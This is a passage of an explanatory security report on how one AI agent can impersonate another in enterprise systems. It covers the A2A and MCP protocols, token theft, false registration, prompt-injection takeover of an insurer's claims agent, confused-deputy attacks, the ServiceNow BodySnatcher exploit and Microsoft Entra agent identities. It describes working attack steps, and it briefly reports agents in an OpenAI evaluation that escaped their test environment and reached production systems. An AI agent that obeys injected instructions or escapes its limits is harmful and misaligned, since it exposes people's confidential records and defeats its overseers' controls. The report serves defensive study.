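# Agent impersonation in enterprise systems: how one AI agent passes as another to reach confidential records

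## What agent impersonation is and how agents prove who they are

Agent impersonation means getting a computer system to treat a request as coming from an AI agent that did not make it. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as querying a database or calling another agent. Companies now let agents fetch confidential records from databases and from one another, so every system that holds records needs a way to tell which agent is making a request. If the system misidentifies the agent, an impostor receives whatever the genuine agent would have received.

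McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security*, an October 2025 playbook for technology executives, gives a hypothetical example of agent impersonation. An attacker forges the digital identity of a claims-processing agent and requests insurance claim histories. The receiving system accepts the forged credentials and releases policyholders' data. McKinsey does not explain how the attacker forged the identity. That omission matters because "forging" an agent's identity can mean several different things, and a company stops each of them with a different check.

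McKinsey calls the risk of one AI agent passing as another "synthetic-identity risk". In insurance, however, "synthetic identity fraud" usually means that criminals invent a person, often from a mix of real and made-up details, and buy policies in that person's name.

### An honest request from start to finish

An insurer might run three agents: an intake agent that receives claims from policyholders, a claims agent that assesses them, and a records agent that controls access to medical and payment histories. A repair firm's agent, which the insurer neither built nor runs, connects to send estimates. This example simplifies a workflow that Glover describes in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems*, written for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. The full workflow also includes agents for medical providers and reinsurers, and is somewhat ahead of current practice. Insurers already automate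 decisions on simple claims, but Glover notes that most companies still keep their agents inside their own organisation, and expects fully automated claims processing at major European insurers only by 2032.

A policyholder logs in to an insurer's app to report a collision and attaches a photograph of the car and a doctor's bill for a neck injury. The login identifies the policyholder, but the AI agent that processes incoming claims also needs its own identity. Companies often give a program a service account, which is an entry in the company directory for software instead of a person, and attach a credential that the program presents to prove its identity. The simplest kind of credential is an API key, a long random string that the receiving system recognises.

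The intake agent now has to pass the case to the claims agent, which it does over Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol agents use to find and call one another. Google released A2A in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, dates the first stable version to March 2026. An agent that takes calls publishes an Agent Card, a document that describes its skills, its address and the credentials it accepts. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as a "self-describing manifest", and whoever runs the agent writes it. The card describes the agent that receives the call, so it is no evidence of who the caller is.

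The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out what happens next. The intake agent reads on the card which credentials the claims agent accepts. It obtains one outside the protocol; here, an administrator installed an API key when setting the agent up. It then attaches the key to every request. While the encrypted connection opens, the intake agent should also confirm that it has reached the right server by checking the claims agent's certificate, a statement signed by a recognised authority that ties the server to its web address. The claims agent must authenticate each request, which means checking who is making it.

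The insurer can also sign the card so that callers can detect tampering. Ghumare cautions that a valid signature shows only that nobody altered the card, so the caller's owner must still decide whether to trust the organisation whose key signed it.

To assess the neck injury, the claims agent needs to know whether the insurer has already paid for earlier treatment. It must get that history from the records agent. A fixed key is poor protection for medical data because it works until someone changes it, so the insurer uses OAuth, the common standard for giving one application limited access to another on someone's behalf. The claims agent proves its identity to a separate authorization server and asks for permission to read claim histories. The server issues a signed access token that lists the agent it was issued to, the system it is meant for, what it permits (called "scopes") and when it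 expires. The claims agent sends this token to the records agent with its question.

A token of this sort is commonly a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it. *RFC 8693*, a January 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues on exchanging one token for another, describes the holder as presenting it "as is without any additional proof of eligibility". The stricter alternative is proof of possession, in which the authorization server ties the token to a secret key. The records agent checks that the requester also holds that key, so a copied token is useless without it.

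When the request arrives, the records agent first authenticates the caller. It verifies the token's signature and expiry date, confirms that the token is meant for the records agent, and concludes that the caller is the claims agent. Next comes authorization, which is deciding whether the claims agent may do what it has requested. A correctly authenticated agent can easily be given too much access. A permission to "read claim histories" would let the claims agent pull the file of every policyholder the insurer has ever had, unless the records agent also checks that the policyholder has an open claim involving an injury.

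Glover thinks current claims platforms go wrong here because they confirm that a system may connect but cannot judge whether a specific action is appropriate. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open-source project that builds identity tools for agents, criticises broad credentials for the same reason, because an agent can authenticate correctly and still reach far more than its task needs. Both sources come from organisations that promote new identity technology, so they may overstate how badly existing systems cope. The distinction between authenticating an agent and authorising its actions is old and undisputed. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) build their proposed project on it in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. How to apply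 it remains an open question. Booth and colleagues ask the public what would count as strong authentication for an AI agent, and how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action. In November 2026 the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as soliciting comments.

The histories are in a database, which the records agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools and data. According to Ghumare, an agent uses MCP to work with a tool and A2A to hand work to another agent. In MCP's terms, the records agent is now a client, and it connects to the database through a program called an MCP server.

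Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the July 2026 revision of the rules for connections over the web, makes authorization optional. If a server implements it, every request must include a token, and the server must check that the token was meant for that server. It may not accept any other token or pass one along. The records agent therefore cannot forward the token it received from the claims agent and has to obtain a new one for the database. The rules also define separate refusals for a missing or invalid token and for a valid token that lacks the necessary permission, so an engineer reading the insurer's logs can tell a caller with no usable credential from one that asked for too much.

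*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the parties to a typical MCP deployment: a user, a host application, one or more clients, servers and authorization servers, and behind them the databases and other services. Each link between two parties is a separate trust relation, and a credential accepted on one link should not be accepted on the next. Tabata stresses that companies have managed such relations with OAuth for years. Agents make the chains of links longer, and they may keep working long after the user has logged off.

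The database returns the payment history, and the records agent passes on the entries about the neck injury. The claims agent can then assess that part of the claim, but it still needs an estimate for the car.

The repair firm's agent is harder to handle because the insurer's directory has no entry for it. AGNTCY describes the usual remedy, in which someone registers the outside agent at the insurer's authorization server, exchanges a secret with the firm and keeps that secret safe, then repeats the process for every partner and every agent. A newer method, now preferred in the MCP rules, uses a web address as the agent's identifier. The authorization server looks up the address to find the agent's details and public keys, so no shared secret is needed. With either method, someone at the insurer must still establish that the applicant really is the repair firm. The outside agent then obtains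 a token, presents it and submits its estimate like any other caller. If it requests the policyholder's medical history, the records agent should refuse, even if the outside agent has proved its identity.

An honest request passes four checks on its way to the records:

1. Is the credential valid?
2. Does its rightful holder present it?
3. Did the issuer verify the party that received the identity?
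4. Is this request within that identity's authority?

### Four ways to pass as the claims agent

Security writers use "impersonation" for at least four different events, so the word alone doesn't identify which check was missing. *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)*, a blog post from Zitadel, which sells identity software, explicitly uses the word for any case in which someone exploits an agent's identity, whether by stealing it, faking it, borrowing it or using it beyond its intended limits.

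The simplest method is to claim another agent's name. An attacker who can reach the records agent sends it a message that claims to be from the claims agent and asks for a file. This should fail because the message carries no valid credential, and the attacker can't forge a token without the authorization server's signature. The attack works if the receiving system takes the caller's name from the message text or another self-description without checking it against a credential. Zitadel points out that services trusted each other's self-descriptions long before there were AI agents. AI agents differ in that they may choose which agents to work with while running, and a language model may decide which ones to trust, whereas this used to be set in a fixed configuration file.

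Impersonation is much easier with a stolen credential. Suppose the attacker finds the claims agent's API key in a log file, or copies a bearer token before it expires. The credential is valid and carries the right name, so the records agent logs an ordinary request from the claims agent. Agents are exposed to this because they work unattended, so their credentials must be kept where the running software can reach them. Zitadel concludes that no identity check would have caught the theft, which is true for API keys and plain bearer tokens but too strong in general. Proof of possession, which Zitadel recommends a few paragraphs later, checks that the sender is the rightful holder. It stops a thief who has only the token, but not one who has also taken the secret key.

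An attacker can register a false agent without stealing anything. The attacker applies to the insurer's authorization server for a new identity under a plausible name, perhaps that of a repair firm the insurer already uses. If the server accepts applications without verifying who sent them, it issues the impostor a valid credential. Every later check on that credential succeeds, including proof of possession, because the server did issue it to the impostor. Using a web address as the identifier helps, since an attacker would have to control the repair firm's site to change what is published there. But as Zitadel warns, the address identifies a document and anyone can point to it, so the server should also make the agent prove that it holds a matching key.

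An attacker can also take over the genuine agent. The attacker hides instructions, known as a prompt injection, in a document attached to a claim. The claims agent's language model follows them, and the agent requests histories that have nothing to do with the case. Breaking into the machine that runs the agent would have the same result. Strictly speaking, this is not impersonation, because the claims agent did make the request. The insurer issued the agent's identity, and the rightful holder presented a valid credential. That leaves only the check on authority, which blocks the request only if the agent's permissions are narrow enough to exclude it.

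McKinsey treats takeover as separate from its forged claims agent, but its own example shows that the two can overlap. A compromised scheduling agent in a hospital asks a clinical-data agent for patient records and presents the task as coming from a licensed physician. The attack combines the takeover of a genuine agent with a false, unsupported claim that a physician made the request. If the hospital relied only on agents proving their identity, it would correctly confirm that the scheduling agent was calling and might still release the records.

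When "agent impersonation" is reported, it helps the insurer to know which of these events took place, because proof of possession does nothing against a false registration, nor does careful registration protect against a stolen key. Narrow permissions limit the damage in every case, but a thief who stays within the claims agent's normal work can still read the files that agent normally reads.

### Impersonation as a permitted feature

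Identity engineers also use "impersonation" in a narrower sense, for something that a system's owner allows on purpose. This sense matters when the records agent needs its new token for the database. The records agent is acting at the claims agent's request, which raises the question of whose name the token should carry.

Impersonation is one of two arrangements that RFC 8693 allows. The authorization server gives the records agent a token that identifies only the claims agent. Jones and colleagues write that the impersonating party is then "indistinguishable" from the other within the rights that the token covers, so a call to the database appears to come from the claims agent. The owner can restrict the arrangement to certain actions, a short period or a single use. Other parts of the identity system may be informed of the impersonation, but the standard does not require it.

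Delegation means acting for someone else while both identities stay visible to the receiving system. The token names the claims agent as the party the request is made for, and an extra "actor" field names the records agent. If the records agent supplies only the claims agent's token when it requests the exchange, the result can only be impersonation. If it also supplies a token that represents itself, the authorization server can issue a token that names both agents, but the standard doesn't require it to.

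Actor fields can nest, so a token may record a whole chain of agents, for instance from the intake agent through the claims agent to the records agent. When the database decides on access, RFC 8693 requires it to consider the party on whose behalf the request is made and the current actor, but to treat earlier actors as information only. An investigator can read the full chain afterwards, but a suspicious link early in it is not supposed to change the decision.

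A stolen bearer token and an authorised impersonation token each present a database with one name and no sign that another party is using it. Nothing in either token shows whether the owner agreed. Delegation improves the record because the acting agent appears under its own name, but a combined token is still open to theft if it is a bearer token. Token exchange can make a theft worse. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server does not authenticate the party requesting an exchange, anyone with a compromised token can exchange it for more tokens.

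The permitted kind of impersonation also happens by accident, without an attacker or a token exchange. Zitadel gives the example of an employee who sets up an agent in a hurry and pastes a personal access token into its settings. If a claims handler at the insurer did this, the agent could reach everything the token gives access to, which is often everything the handler can reach. The records agent's log would attribute each of the handler's agent's requests to the handler. If someone later stole the token, requests from the handler, the agent and the thief would all appear in the log under the handler's name.

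## Where agent protocols leave identity unchecked

The insurer's records agent should release a file only if the request passes four checks: the credential is valid, it was issued to a verified party, its rightful holder is presenting it, and it authorizes the request. Passing one check doesn't make up for missing another, so an attacker needs to find only one that the insurer left out.

The records agent cannot make all of these checks itself. It relies on the authorization server to tie the token to a secret key, and on whoever verified the party behind the identity, perhaps months earlier. To judge authority, it needs to know what the request is for, which is not always clear when the request is in ordinary English.

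A2A and MCP specify some of these checks and leave others to the companies that use them. In both specifications, "must" marks a requirement, "should" marks a recommendation that a developer can set aside for good reason, and "may" marks an option. Most of the gaps occur where an important check is marked only "should" or "may".

### A name without a credential

Any records agent that follows the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* rejects a message sent in the claims agent's name without a credential. Impersonation is harder to catch when the repair firm's agent presents its own valid token and writes in the message that it is passing on a question from the claims agent. The records agent correctly authenticates the caller as the repair firm, but its language model then reads the claims agent's name in the message and answers as if the claims agent had asked, even though no credential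 supports that name. Experiments would have to show how readily models make this mistake. Developers can prevent it by having ordinary code take the caller's name from the token and decide on access before the model sees the request.

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so a database server that requires no credentials still conforms. MCP's authorization rules also exempt servers that run on the same machine as the agent and exchange data with it directly. These servers should instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system gives a program when it starts. An attacker who compromises that machine could therefore impersonate the agent.

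An attacker can also impersonate the records agent to deceive the claims agent. The claims agent relies on the records agent's Agent Card for the address to call and the kind of credential to send. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, anyone who can substitute a card can direct calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement. If calls were redirected to the attacker's host, the claims agent would send its question, and perhaps its API key, to the attacker.

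A signature on the card can expose the substitution, but A2A does not require one. Cards "may" carry signatures, and a client "should" verify at least one before trusting a card. A later, weaker instruction in the specification is to verify signatures "when present", which does nothing against an impostor's unsigned card. In AG2's framework, signing and verifying are both off by default, and a developer can turn on one without the other.

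A2A also allows a signature to include a link to the signer's public key. If the claims agent relies on that link, a valid signature proves only that whoever signed the card controls the key, which is also true of an impostor's card. Clients may keep their own store of trusted keys, which solves the problem for partners the insurer already knows. Web certificates also give some protection. A2A only recommends checking them, but common networking software does so by default, so an attacker would probably find it easier to tamper with a directory of agents than to intercept the connection.

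Long jobs create a similar weakness. If the repair firm needs a day to prepare an estimate, the claims agent can give the firm an address to notify when the estimate is ready. A2A requires the claims agent to authenticate notifications with the credential it set, but setting one is optional. Without one, anybody who learns the address could send a false estimate. Checking that the notification refers to a task the claims agent started, as the specification recommends, makes this harder. The impostor obtains no records this way but may change what the insurer pays.

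### Stolen tokens and tokens that outlive their task

An agent with a copy of another agent's bearer token passes the check meant for the rightful holder. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) lists the client's storage and a server's cache or logs as places where tokens can be copied.

As countermeasures, the same document requires secure storage and recommends short lifetimes. Some clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. For types of client that cannot keep a secret, the authorization server must keep replacing the refresh token. The document does not include proof of possession among its countermeasures. An agent may prove that it holds a private key when it requests a token, but this protects only the request, and the access token it receives is still a bearer token.

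MCP requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. For example, a token for an insurer's claims database won't work on its payroll system, but the thief can still use it to read claim histories until it expires.

A2A can expose credentials to agents that were not meant to have them. An agent that lacks a permission in the middle of a task can pause and ask its client to obtain it, and the client can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Suppose the records agent needs approval to fetch a file from a hospital. It asks the claims agent, which asks the intake agent, which asks a claims handler. If the handler approves, the hospital's token should go straight to the records agent over a separate secure channel. But the parties can agree to send it back through A2A messages, and then the intake agent and the claims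 agent both see it. The specification acknowledges this exposure and recommends, but does not require, tying the credential to the agent that requested it.

A token can also remain valid after the work it was issued for is finished. If the claims agent settles the neck injury claim at ten o'clock and its token expires at eleven, the right agent still has a valid token for that hour, so only a check on authority could stop a request. To make that check, the records agent would need to know that the claim had closed.

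A2A gives every task an identifier and a status, such as "completed" or "canceled". However, AGNTCY found that A2A has no standard way to tie a credential to a task or to withdraw it when the task ends. According to a working draft that AGNTCY quotes, A2A does not define the scope, validity or revocation of a permission that an agent obtains mid-task. Under the draft, an agent must not treat a pause in the task as permission in itself. It also must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task, unless the agent's developer, the credential's issuer or an A2A extension has provided for that.

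Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an agent's permissions tend to grow. When a server refuses a request because the token lacks a permission, the client can ask for a new token. MCP has the client request everything it requested before plus whatever the server now requires, so that the agent keeps the permissions it still needs. An insurer's claims agent that began with open claims, then needed payment histories, and months later needed letters from lawyers could end up with a token for all of them. Short token lifetimes do not help much, because each new token can carry the whole list. MCP also advises clients to request only the permissions their work requires, and the authorization server can refuse the rest, so the agent's access depends largely on whether anyone at the insurer removes permissions it no longer needs.

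### Who may register an agent

Dynamic client registration, an OAuth procedure, makes it easy to register a false agent, which defeats the check on whether the issuer verified the party. A program sends the authorization server a description of itself, including any name the applicant chooses, and receives a client identifier without any action by a user.

Registration alone does not give the attacker access to records. According to AGNTCY, registration can limit which permissions a client may request, but the authorization server grants permissions later. The attacker still needs a claims handler to approve access on a consent page, or an insurer policy that grants permissions to any registered agent. The false name makes the handler more likely to approve, because the consent page shows the name of a firm the insurer uses.

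MCP allowed this because, as Model Context Protocol explained on its blog, clients and servers often have no earlier relationship, and an operator cannot always know which clients will connect. In the June revision of the rules, Model Context Protocol (2025) therefore recommended support for dynamic registration. In the November revision, Model Context Protocol (2025) recommended Client ID Metadata Documents instead and made dynamic registration optional. *Client Registration* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), part of the July 2026 revision, marks dynamic registration as deprecated, which means that new software should not use it.

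Besides security, another motive was that few companies had authorization servers that offered dynamic registration. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, cites a test by the security company Obsidian Security in which only 4 percent of 660 authorization endpoints supported it. Parecki (2025), in *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec*, described the aim as rules that would work for large companies as well as hobbyists. Parecki helped with those rules and co-wrote the internet draft that defines the new method. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal to adopt the method, servers could trust clients without prior coordination and keep full control over access.

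The new method uses a web address as the agent's identifier. When the repair firm's agent asks for access, the authorization server fetches the document at that address. It checks that the identifier in the document matches the address exactly and that the document lists the return address where the agent wants the approval sent. The server then shows the handler a consent page with the name from the document, and issues a token if the handler agrees.

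At this point the authorization server has verified control of a web address, but not that the address belongs to the firm the insurer does business with. An attacker could buy a similar-looking domain and publish a well-formed document there under the firm's name. A list of approved domains would stop this, but the Model Context Protocol makes such lists optional. Compiling that list is the insurer's real identity check, because someone has to find out which domain belongs to the repair firm.

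Model Context Protocol (MCP) also states that the documents cannot by themselves prevent impersonation through "localhost", the address a computer uses for itself. Suppose a claims handler's desktop assistant receives its approvals there. A malicious program on the same computer can present the assistant's identifier and wait for the approval at the same address. The document is genuine and lists that address, and the consent page shows the assistant's real name. MCP also ensures that only the program that began a request can complete it, but this doesn't help when the malicious program began the request. The authorization server must show the handler which host will receive the approval, but that is "localhost" for both programs. The server should add a warning, and it may demand further proof of which program is asking.

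Dynamic registration remains available for older authorization servers. A client that supports every method should use an identifier registered in advance if it has one, then try a metadata document, and use dynamic registration if neither is available. An authorization server that still offers open registration will give an identifier to an impostor who asks.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats from a software security non-profit, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to query a database. An attacker who could not run a privileged query persuades the agent to run it.

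At the insurer, a claimant might attach a document containing an instruction for the claims agent to compare the injury with those of several named neighbours. The claims agent then requests the neighbours' histories. Its token is valid, it presents the token itself, and the insurer issued its identity. If the records agent checks only whether the claims agent may read histories, it will release them. It should check whether the claims agent may read each requested history for the claim it is handling.

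A2A requires an authorization check on every request but lets the developer decide what to check. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists things the check "may" consider, including the skill requested, the action attempted and the company's data policies. An agent must limit results to what the caller may see, even if the caller sets no filter, and must check access before running any query that could reveal whether a record exists. But each agent defines what its callers may see, so a records agent would conform even if its policy let any of the insurer's agents read any history.

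This freedom is reasonable, since a protocol for every industry can hardly include an insurer's rules on medical files. But the structure of A2A messages makes such rules harder to enforce. AGNTCY notes that a request has no field for the skill the caller wants to use. The Agent Card can list the permissions each skill needs, but the receiving agent has to infer from free text which skill the message is about. An MCP request does name the tool, so the insurer can configure its database server to accept the claims agent's calls to a look-up tool and refuse its calls to an export tool. The records agent can apply a similar rule only after the message has been interpreted, usually by the language model the attacker is trying to mislead.

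The A2A specification supports AGNTCY's wider point, since it states that authorization boundaries are "not prescribed by the protocol". AGNTCY's main real-world example is less convincing. In a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, agents told to solve a security benchmark exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY attributes the incident to tying authority to the agent instead of the task. But the agents bypassed their permissions by exploiting the flaw, so narrower permissions would not have prevented the escape, though they might have limited what the agents could do afterwards.

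In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), "confused deputy" refers to a different problem, which can occur without a language model. Suppose the insurer reaches a hospital's records through an MCP server that uses the same fixed identifier with the hospital for every client. The hospital cannot tell the clients apart, so it may treat a handler's consent for one as consent for another. An attacker could then register a new client with the MCP server, steal an authorization code (short-lived proof that a user approved access), and obtain a token the handler never agreed to. The protocol's rules require such a server to get the user's consent separately for each dynamically registered client. Separate consent would not help the claims agent with the neighbours' names in its inbox, which needs narrower permissions.

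### How threat lists classify impersonation

In December 2025, OWASP published an updated catalogue of 17 threats and a shorter Top 10 for agentic applications (OWASP, 2025). The catalogue has an entry called "Identity Spoofing & Impersonation / Agent Identity Compromise", but the Top 10 has no separate entry for impersonation. Leaked credentials come under "Identity & Privilege Abuse", which Microsoft summarises as exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles. Spoofed messages between agents come under "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication", which Microsoft summarises as spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages because of weak authentication or integrity checks.

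Neither list sorts attacks by the missing check, so the matches in this table are approximate.

| Failure at the insurer | Check it defeats | Catalogue of 17 threats | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message in the claims agent's name, no credential | Valid credential | Identity spoofing; communication poisoning; protocol abuse | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| Copied bearer token | Rightful holder | Identity spoofing | Identity and privilege abuse |
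| Token that outlives its task | Authority | Privilege compromise | Identity and privilege abuse |
| False repair agent with a real registration | Verified party | Identity spoofing; rogue agents | Supply chain; rogue agents |
| Claims agent tricked into fetching other files | Authority | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; identity spoofing | Goal hijack; identity and privilege abuse |

The entries in OWASP's catalogue overlap heavily. Impersonation has its own entry, but "Rogue Agents" also describes a rogue agent that impersonates a financial approval agent, and "Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems" describes an attack in which one agent falsely authenticates another. "Privilege Compromise" describes a rogue agent that inherits legitimate credentials.

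The impersonation entry also mixes credential theft with agent takeover. In one scenario, titled "Agent Identity Spoofing", an attacker compromises an HR agent and uses its permissions to create fraudulent accounts. The genuine HR agent makes those requests, so no identity is false. In another, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage. The difference matters, as OWASP's own definition shows, because a thief who holds an agent's credential can call the company's systems directly, bypassing the agent's conversational interface and its guardrails. An attacker who manipulates the agent through its prompts still has to get past those guardrails. If the insurer has put its safety rules in the claims agent's instructions, they may hinder a manipulative claimant but will not affect the thief.

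The lists therefore help a company check that it has not overlooked a type of attack, but they are poor for counting attacks. Two companies could file the same kind of break-in under different entries, and no single entry in the Top 10 would give a total for agent impersonation.

### Whether these failures are new

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is specific to AI agents. According to Security Boulevard's trade-press article *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025), agents will greatly enlarge what security teams, many already overstretched, have to defend, but none of the Top 10 threats is "particularly novel". The A2A specification similarly treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and relies on established web security for their identity.

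AGNTCY argues that agents break the assumption in older identity systems that the requester is a person or a service account standing in for one. An agent may exist for a single task or change roles with the context, and it acts without a person to vouch for each step. Zitadel's point that a language model may choose an agent's partners at run time also supports this view. OWASP takes a middle position, calling its threats "either new or agentic variations of existing threats".

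If a fixed script replaced the claims agent's language model, a thief could still copy its bearer token, the token would still outlive its task, and an attacker could still register a false repair agent. MCP's version of the confused deputy attack would also still work, because it exploits a consent procedure. The sceptics are right about all of these problems, and the insurer can draw on years of experience with service accounts to deal with them. Short-lived programs are not new either, since cloud systems have long started and stopped software automatically.

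The script would, however, ignore the claimant's request to look up the neighbours. It would send estimates only to preconfigured addresses, whereas an agent that chooses a partner by reading Agent Cards can choose a false one. The script would also send the same few requests every day, so the insurer could list them in advance and refuse everything else. An agent's legitimate requests vary from claim to claim, so nobody can list them all. The new problems are therefore mostly in checking authority and choosing a partner, which are also the parts that A2A specifies least.

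### How often the gaps exist

A specification shows what a conforming product may leave out, but not what companies actually leave out. The insurer could sign every card, demand proof of possession and approve each partner's domain, and still comply with A2A and MCP. It could also ignore a requirement, and an attacker might be the first to notice.

The only count in this material is partly reassuring. If only 4 percent of the endpoints in Obsidian Security's test supported dynamic registration, few of them could have given an identifier to an unknown applicant that way. But AuthZed describes them as standard authorization endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about servers that companies set up specially for agents.

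OWASP gives real examples of other attacks on agents, but not of impersonation. When it announced the Top 10, it attached a named case to five of the first seven entries, such as EchoLeak for goal hijacking and an exploit of GitHub's MCP server for the supply chain, but none to the two entries that cover impersonation. Its longer catalogue illustrates supply-chain attacks with incidents at Amazon and Replit, while all six scenarios under identity spoofing are hypothetical. The lack of examples is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful impersonation looks like normal traffic and may never be recorded. Researchers have to test the products that companies use to find out whether the gaps exist there.

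## Demonstrations on commercial agent platforms

Security researchers have impersonated agents on two widely used products, ServiceNow's platform for workplace tasks and Microsoft's Entra directory of staff and software accounts. These demonstrations prove that each attack is possible on the configuration the researchers used, but they don't measure how many companies have that configuration or how often criminals exploit it.

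Most of the researchers work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to choose dramatic examples. But ServiceNow confirmed the most serious flaw, and the researchers who tested Entra published their methods, so others can check the results.

### BodySnatcher: one secret for every ServiceNow customer

Companies use ServiceNow to handle IT support, staff requests and customer cases. They can connect outside chat services such as Slack to its chatbot, Virtual Agent, and ServiceNow later let outside AI agents connect the same way. In October 2025 Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that an outsider with no account could use this connection to run a company's AI agents while posing as any of its employees. AppOmni named the flaw "BodySnatcher" (CVE-2025-12420).

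The attack worked because two identity checks were weak. For one of them, ServiceNow used a fixed secret to confirm that a message came from an approved outside agent, but it shipped the same secret to every customer. Anyone who learned it could pass as an approved agent at any company where connections to outside agents were active.

The platform then matched the email address in the message to an employee's account and treated the outside agent as working for that employee, without requiring further proof.

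If an insurer handled its claims on ServiceNow, an attacker who knew the secret and a claims manager's email address could have started a conversation as that manager, without needing the manager's password or the code from the manager's phone.

At first Costello could do little with this access. The platform sent replies to an address set in advance, so an impostor could send messages but never see the answers. The worst use Costello found was to send human support staff a fraudulent request in a colleague's name.

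The flaw became critical when Costello found that the chatbot could also start AI agents. ServiceNow's separate interface for calls between agents required an account, but an attacker could start the same agents through the chatbot without one. Any active agent would run if the employee named in the message had permission to use it, although customers generally believed that an agent could run only in a channel where they had deployed it.

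ServiceNow also gave every customer example agents, one of which could create records in any table of the customer's database. Posing as an administrator, Costello instructed this agent to create a new user account and give it administrator rights. Costello then reset the new account's password and logged in with full control of the platform.

The agent requested approval before each change. Companies often rely on this safeguard to keep a person in charge, but it protects them only if the platform can verify who is approving. Here the agent requested approval from the supposed administrator, so Costello could approve the changes without even seeing the requests.

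Costello's demonstration ended with the administrator account. AppOmni says such an account could reach data including customers' Social Security numbers, healthcare information and financial records. At the insurer, someone using the account could have opened every claim file on the platform.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by changing the shared secret and removing the powerful example agent. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". The flaw affected two parts of the platform:

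- Now Assist AI Agents, the application that provides the agents, which ServiceNow fixed in versions 5.1.18 and 5.2.19.
- Virtual Agent API, the interface that accepts outside messages, which ServiceNow fixed in versions 3.15.2 and 4.0.4.

According to AppOmni, customers whose systems ServiceNow hosts need to do nothing. ServiceNow was more cautious, writing in its advisory that the update went to "the majority of hosted instances" (quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*). According to the public record, ServiceNow also supplied updates to hosted customers with "unique configurations" and to customers who run the software themselves. Both groups should check which version they have.

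There is no sign that criminals used BodySnatcher. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known cases, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the flaw's public record. CISA made that entry on 14 January 2026, two days after the record appeared, so it is weak evidence about later attacks on customers who had not updated. But by then most hosted customers had been safe for over ten weeks.

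AppOmni, which sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, calls BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". Only half of the attack was AI-driven. The impersonation relied on a shared secret and an unverified email address, old mistakes that would have allowed it on a platform with no AI. The agent then let the attacker create an administrator account by sending a one-way message.

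The attack also required active connections for outside agents, a privileged employee's email address, and an active agent powerful enough to carry it out. These requirements were not hard to meet, since the agent came with the application and work email addresses are easy to find.

ServiceNow's update does not cover connections and agents that customers built themselves. AppOmni warns that some of these may contain the same mistakes, and recommends requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from an authenticator app, whenever the platform links an outside requester to an employee's account. This extra check would have stopped BodySnatcher before any agent ran.

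### How Microsoft Entra identifies agents

Each Microsoft customer has at least one tenant, a separate area of the Entra directory that holds its accounts and permissions. A corporate group may have several, such as one for each subsidiary. Entra Agent ID, the part of the directory for AI agents, is now generally available, according to *Entra Agent IDs* (Bertram, 2026). Microsoft's own tools for building agents, Copilot Studio and Foundry, already use it.

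Datadog's *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a series of posts from a company that sells monitoring and security software, explains the four kinds of object involved. An insurer might use them like this:

| Entra object | Purpose | Example at the insurer | Holds a credential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent blueprint | Template for a group of agents | "Claims department agents" | Yes |
| Blueprint principal | Represents the blueprint in one tenant and creates agent identities there | The blueprint's entry in the insurer's tenant | No |
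| Agent identity | The account under which one agent works, with its own permissions | The claims agent | No |
| Agent user | Optional user account for an agent that needs a mailbox or access to Teams | The claims agent's mailbox | No |

The claims agent has no credential of its own, so it signs in with the blueprint's. Software holding that credential requests a token from Entra and specifies the claims agent as the identity to act as. It then exchanges this token for a second token, which carries the claims agent's name and permissions. The system that holds the claim histories receives the second token and treats the request as coming from the claims agent.

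Anyone with the blueprint's credential can follow the same steps and specify a different agent. If the insurer had made its intake, claims and records agents from that blueprint, a thief could act as any of the three.

Microsoft's design prevents an older kind of attack. With ordinary applications, an attacker inside a company's tenant can sometimes add a new secret to the application's local account and sign in as the application. This does not work on agent identities and blueprint principals because they cannot hold credentials. However, the design also makes the blueprint's credential far more valuable to attackers.

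According to Datadog, a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant. A blueprint used in three tenants could therefore have 750 agent identities, and one stolen credential would work for all of them. Each identity can also have one agent user, so there could be as many as 750 user accounts as well. An ordinary application used in the same three tenants would have only three identities.

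These figures are upper limits, and Datadog does not report how many agents companies make from one blueprint. The number of agents also matters less than what they are allowed to do. An attacker would gain more from one agent that can read every claim history than from 200 agents that book meeting rooms.

### Who can take over a blueprint

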